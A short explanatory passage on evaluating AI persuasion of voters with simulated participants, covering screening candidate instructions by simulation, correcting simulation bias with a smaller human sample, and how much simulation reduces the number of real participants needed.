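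Hullman and colleagues consider it sound to use simulation to find promising ideas, which researchers then test on people. An evaluator might try fifty sets of instructions on simulated voters and take the best five to a human trial, although a poor simulator could lead them to discard the most dangerous ones.

Researchers can also use a smaller human sample to correct the bias in a large simulated one. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 conversations estimates the AI's lead at 9 points. If the simulation overestimates the lead by 4 points in a subset where real people also took part, the corrected estimate is 5 points.

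The better a simulation predicts individual answers, the fewer real people the evaluator needs. If simulated and real answers correlate at .5 and the simulated sample is very large, 1,200 real people give about the same precision as 1,600 would without the simulation. But asking people for their starting opinion is cheaper and can reduce the required sample by more. Simulations depend heavily on that same opinion, so they may add little once the evaluator has adjusted for it.
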